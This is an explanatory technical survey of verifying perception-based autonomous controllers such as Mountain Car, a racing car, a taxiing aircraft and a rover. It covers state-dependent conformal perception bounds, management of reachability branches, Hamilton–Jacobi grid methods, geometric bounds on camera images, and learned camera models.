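If the error is at most 2 centimetres, a car that starts within 2 centimetres of the middle stays there. But near the corner, the error can reach 50 centimetres for up to two scans. A verifier with one error bound for all states must allow 50 centimetres at every scan. Its bound on q grows to 26, 38, 44 and then 47 centimetres, so the proof fails at the fourth scan. With a separate error bound for the corner, q reaches at most 38 centimetres, then falls to 20, 11 and less, and the proof succeeds.

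*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) measured this effect on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must gain momentum to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a camera image, and blur makes its errors much larger in some places than in others. With one error bound for the whole track, the reachable set grew to 0.94 units wide, more than half of the 1.8-unit track. With a separate bound for each of seven regions, its width never exceeded 0.115 units.

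### Conformal prediction from nine test runs

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose we drive the car nine times while a separate positioning system records its true location. The largest estimation error in each run, in centimetres and in increasing order, is

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 40

We then make a tenth run under the same conditions. Its largest error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a one in ten chance of ranking tenth, above 40 centimetres, so 40 centimetres is a 90% bound. It has a two in ten chance of ranking ninth or tenth, above 12 centimetres, so 12 centimetres is an 80% bound. This argument works for any distribution of errors.

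In general, with N recorded runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the recorded error with rank

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a 95% bound from nine runs, the rank is 10, but there are only nine errors. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) adds an infinite error to the end of the list, so the bound is infinite. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 runs.

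The ranking argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. The stated probability is an average over both the recorded runs and the new one. If all nine recorded runs happened to be unusually good, new runs would exceed the bound more often than the stated probability implies.

We rank whole runs because the errors within one run are related. If a network's estimate of the car's position is wrong at one scan, it will probably be wrong at the next. Bounding each time step separately and dividing the 5% among the steps would also be valid, but with 90 steps, finite bounds would require at least 1,799 runs.

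### Bounds that depend on the state

Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions. They record the largest error that occurs in each region during each run of the car, and use these maxima to compute a conformal bound for each region with failure probability α/M. All M bounds therefore hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, the sets computed by worst-case reachability with these bounds contain the state at every step.

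More regions do not always help. With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, a single bound for all states is the 75th-largest recorded error, whereas with seven regions each bound is the tenth-largest error in its region. Dividing the states helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to make up for these stricter ranks. Where the cuts fall also matters. When Waite and colleagues cut the track into equal parts, five regions gave a largest set of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for four.

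*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, published in December 2025, extends the method to regions in several dimensions. It also allows unequal shares of α, so a region with a few very large errors can have a larger share and therefore a tighter bound. A genetic algorithm chooses the cuts and the shares:

1. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, each of which divides the states into boxes.
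2. It scores each set by a weighted sum of its error bounds. Regions that the runs visit often count for more, and so do early time steps, because an early error has longer to grow.
3. It keeps the better half, then creates new candidates by combining pairs of survivors and changing some cuts and shares at random.
4. It repeats this for 100 generations and returns the best candidate.

The regions must come from one group of runs and the final bounds from another. Otherwise the search could pick cuts that happen to fit the recorded errors, and the bounds would be too tight.

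The boxes don't have to follow the slanted or curved jump sets of a range sensor. If a box also contains states with small errors, the bound for those states is wider than necessary but still valid.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs are independent and that the future run has the same distribution of starting states, controller and sensor conditions as they did. If engineers retrain the controller, they need new calibration runs, because the robot may visit different places. The method also needs the robot's true state during calibration and an accurate model of its motion.

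### A bound that changes creates branches

The error bound jumps at the boundaries between regions. If a reachable set crosses a boundary, the verifier follows a separate branch for each region, as it does when a ray could hit either of two surfaces.

A verifier could avoid this split by using the larger bound for the whole set. In the hallway example, a bound of 50 centimetres also covers errors of up to 2 centimetres, so the result is sound. But the verifier would then compute a wider range of commands for the states with small errors. Both 2025 studies instead use Verisig, the tool from the racing-car proofs, to follow the regions separately.

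To save time, Waite and colleagues delete any branch that lies entirely inside another. They check for such branches by comparing bounding boxes whenever Verisig performs shrink-wrapping, which replaces a Taylor model with one that has no error interval. With seven regions, this reduced the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the largest reachable set.

### Clustering and enclosing overlapping branches

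Many branches overlap without one containing the other. The December 2025 study merges these once their number exceeds a limit B:

1. It puts a bounding box around each branch and finds the box's midpoint.
2. It sorts the midpoints into B clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. In each cluster, it averages the branches' Taylor models, both the polynomials and the error intervals.
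4. It bounds how far each branch can lie above or below this average, and widens the average's error interval to cover the largest differences.
5. It shrink-wraps the result if the error interval has become too large, then deletes any branches that lie inside it.

Suppose two branches describe a car's position in metres as 1.00 + 0.02ξ and 1.01 + 0.03ξ, where ξ runs from −1 to 1. Their average is 1.005 + 0.025ξ. The first branch lies up to 1 centimetre below the average and the second up to 1 centimetre above it, so the merged branch is

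1.005 + 0.025ξ + [−0.01, 0.01]

The merged set covers positions from 0.97 to 1.04 metres. The original branches together cover 0.98 to 1.04, so merging has added 1 centimetre. Merging adds much more if the branches are far apart, because the merged set includes the space between them.

The study tested the method on a simulated model of the racing car with 21 rays. A network and a particle filter estimate the car's error in heading and distance from a reference path. The controller steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the total error. Whenever the estimate could have either sign, the verifier has to follow both commands, and this caused most of the branching. The limit on branches had these effects:

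| Maximum branches | Total area of reachable sets | Proven distance from the walls | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 |

Raising the limit above 100 did not increase the proven distance from the walls. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, and most of the branches appear later.

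### How much the regions helped

The baseline in both studies is a conformal method that gives each time step its own bound instead of each region. For each system, the December study recorded 4,000 runs. It used half to choose the regions and bounds and the other half to test them, with a target of 95%. The table compares the regional bounds with the baseline version that gave the smallest reachable sets:

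| System | Bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Proven distance from the walls | Hours | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.36 | – | 256 | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car | by time step | 5.51 | – | 48 | 94.2% |
| racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 | 97.5% |
| racing car | by time step | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 195.5 | 94.6% |

On Mountain Car, using the regions made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. With only two or three regions, the sets were larger than the best baseline's. On the racing car, the total area fell by half a percent, and the proven distance from the walls rose by about a centimetre. The gain may have been so small because the controller gives the same full steering command for all estimates with the same sign, so a tighter error bound matters only when the estimate is close to zero.

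The regional bounds covered 97.5% of the car's test runs, more than the required 95%. Adding up the regions' failure probabilities can overestimate the overall failure probability, because one run can exceed several bounds at once. A less conservative way of combining the regions could therefore make the bounds tighter.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid

Another way to verify a controller against bounded estimation errors is to compute a safety margin for every state on a grid. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller receives x + e, where x is the true state and e is an error within known limits. A function l(x) measures the distance to failure and is zero or negative in a failure state. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that a run starting from state x at time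 t reaches before the final time under the worst possible errors.

At the final time V equals l, and the method works backwards from there in short steps of length Δ:

V(x, t − Δ) ≈ the smaller of l(x) and V(x, t) + Δ · min over e of [∇V · F(x, π(x + e))]

Here F is the robot's velocity through the state space and ∇V is the slope of V. At each grid point, the method finds the sensor error that makes the controller's command reduce the margin fastest. If the current distance to failure is smaller than the resulting margin, the method uses that distance instead. A state is safe if V is still positive when the computation reaches the starting time.

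For a simple controller, the worst error follows directly from the formula. For a neural network, the method uses α,β-CROWN to bound the commands that the possible estimates can produce, then takes the worst command within those bounds. This may overestimate the danger but cannot underestimate it.

A grid can represent a safe set of any shape, including one with holes or separate pieces. In a test with a simulated rover, the set-based tool NNV produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those of Lin and colleagues.

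The failure function l must be Lipschitz continuous, which the distance to an obstacle always is. The standard theory also requires the closed-loop velocity to vary continuously with the state. Treating the estimate as x + e keeps the sensor's jumps out of the equations, but the limits on e must be wide enough to cover the errors those jumps cause. A value computed on a finite grid only approximates V, so a strict proof would need to bound the error between grid points.

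Lin and colleagues first verified a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway using estimates from camera images. They set the error limits to cover a chosen share of the errors on simulated test images. The aircraft stayed on the runway for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68% of these errors. This percentage applies to individual images rather than whole runs, so if a run used 20 images with independent errors, all 20 would be within the limits only about 94% of the time.

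The aircraft has three state variables, and its grid of about a million points took at most two seconds to solve on a graphics processor (GPU). A rover whose position errors grow while its headlights are off needed a fourth dimension for time, and its grid had 100 million points. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes, and computing V took about 20 seconds. Each further variable would multiply the number of points by about 100.

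Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, handle more than four variables by training a neural network to approximate V. They use V to override a controller when the system approaches danger, rather than to verify a fixed controller. Their state includes the estimate and its covariance, which describes how uncertain the estimate is, so the method can account for a robot that loses accuracy as it drives away from a beacon. With three estimated quantities, the state has nine variables. On one slice where they could also compute the unsafe sets on a grid, the learned sets overlapped the grid-computed ones by 92% to 95%.

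The guarantee applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. In a simulated pursuit, the guaranteed probability of being safe at any given instant was at least 98.9%, but up to 2.5% of five-second runs ended in a collision. With a filter that did not account for the estimate's uncertainty, up to 30.4% ended in a collision. The method also assumes normally distributed errors and a differentiable measurement function, so it does not cover a raw range reading that jumps at a corner.

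### Cameras and the edges of objects

Cameras have a similar problem to range sensors. When the edge of an object moves across a pixel, the pixel changes from the object's colour to the background's. The change is usually steep rather than instantaneous, because the pixel collects light from a small area. The size of the change is limited by the pixel's brightness range, however far away the background is, but one moving edge can change hundreds of pixels at once.

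Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the images by treating each object separately. Every object has a picture and a mask that marks which pixels it covers. The robot's state determines how far each object shifts or rotates. The method then:

- interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so a mask changes continuously from covered to uncovered as the object moves
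- computes upper and lower linear bounds on each pixel of each picture and mask
- combines the objects in a fixed order from back to front, using the masks to decide how much of the background shows through
- passes the resulting image bounds through the network and the dynamics.

If an edge could lie anywhere across three pixels, each of those pixels could show the object, the background or a mixture. The bounds for each pixel must therefore include every colour between those of the object and the background, much as the hull of two range readings includes every distance between them. With a smaller set of states, the edge can cross fewer pixels, so fewer pixels need such wide bounds.

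Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets several steps ahead for three simulated tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one set of images at that size took 4 to 26 seconds. The reachable sets were looser at higher resolution, but each resolution had its own controller, so the number of pixels may not be the only cause. The method also needs a scene that divides neatly into known objects.

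Moving a camera can change which object is in front. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images a camera could capture from a range of positions, in scenes with more than 100,000 small blobs of colour. When the depth order is uncertain, it merges the possible orders, which makes the bounds too wide.

### Learned models of the camera

When a scene is too complex to describe object by object, a neural network can learn to generate the camera's images. Researchers mainly disagree about how to represent differences between images taken from the same state.

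A generative adversarial network uses random inputs to vary the images it generates. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that these inputs have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range of them, and therefore many images that the camera would never produce. The paper's model instead generates exactly one image for each state, and is trained to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's command. In four simulated tasks, its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generative adversarial network.

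A large set of states still produces a wide range of images. If simulations suggest that an undecided set contains both starting states that meet the requirement and starting states that violate it, Geng and colleagues split the set along the estimated boundary between them. They split the remaining undecided sets along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. In a pole-balancing task with four state variables, these two rules left 8.18% of starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when splitting along every variable.

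Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Their stochastic model adds a few inputs that represent physical conditions, and a proof covers every combination of them within stated ranges. The conditions can change independently at every step, which is more cautious than necessary for conditions such as weather.

They used this model for a colour version of the emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car must stop before an obstacle. Of the 10,000 patches of starting states, they proved 4,677 safe and found crashes in 3,498. The other 1,825 remained undecided, nearly all because they had not yet been analysed. The analysis took 550 GPU-hours.

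More accurate perception was harder to verify. A large attention-based network estimated the obstacle's distance with an average error of 17 centimetres, and 10 patches were verified with it in about 10 GPU-hours. A smaller convolutional network had an average error of 38 centimetres, and 120 patches were verified with it.

A learned camera model is usually continuous, so it cannot reproduce a true jump. This matters less for a camera than for a range sensor because real pixels also change gradually at edges. The larger problem is the difference between generated and real images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their generated images matched simulated ones, but did not prove a bound on the difference from a real camera's images. The conformal method avoids this problem if its calibration runs use the real sensor.

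### What a 95% guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee holds on average over starting positions, not for every one as a worst-case proof does. If a car starts at random in a 20-centimetre range, a 95% guarantee still allows a 1-centimetre strip from which every run leaves the computed sets. Jumps in the sensor readings could produce such a strip, because a ray may graze a corner only from a narrow band of positions.

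The guarantee also weakens over repeated runs. If each of 14 independent runs has a 95% guarantee of staying in its computed set, the guaranteed probability that all of them do is only 49%. A run that leaves its set does not necessarily end in a crash, but the proof no longer covers it.

However, recorded errors can include effects that a worst-case proof omits, such as the reflections in the racing car's hallway. A conformal bound computed from runs in that hallway would account for the reflections, but it would hold only while the conditions stayed the same. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this limit by modelling the estimates with ranges of probabilities, then using new data to check how well those ranges fit a new environment.

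Higher confidence requires many more runs. A finite 99.9% bound needs at least 999 runs with one region, or 8,999 with nine regions that split the failure probability equally. With the same equal split, the 115 real hallway runs used to train the model of failed rays would support at most five regions at 95%, and each bound would be the largest error observed in its region. Those runs also would not meet the method's assumptions, because several different controllers drove the car and nobody recorded its true position.
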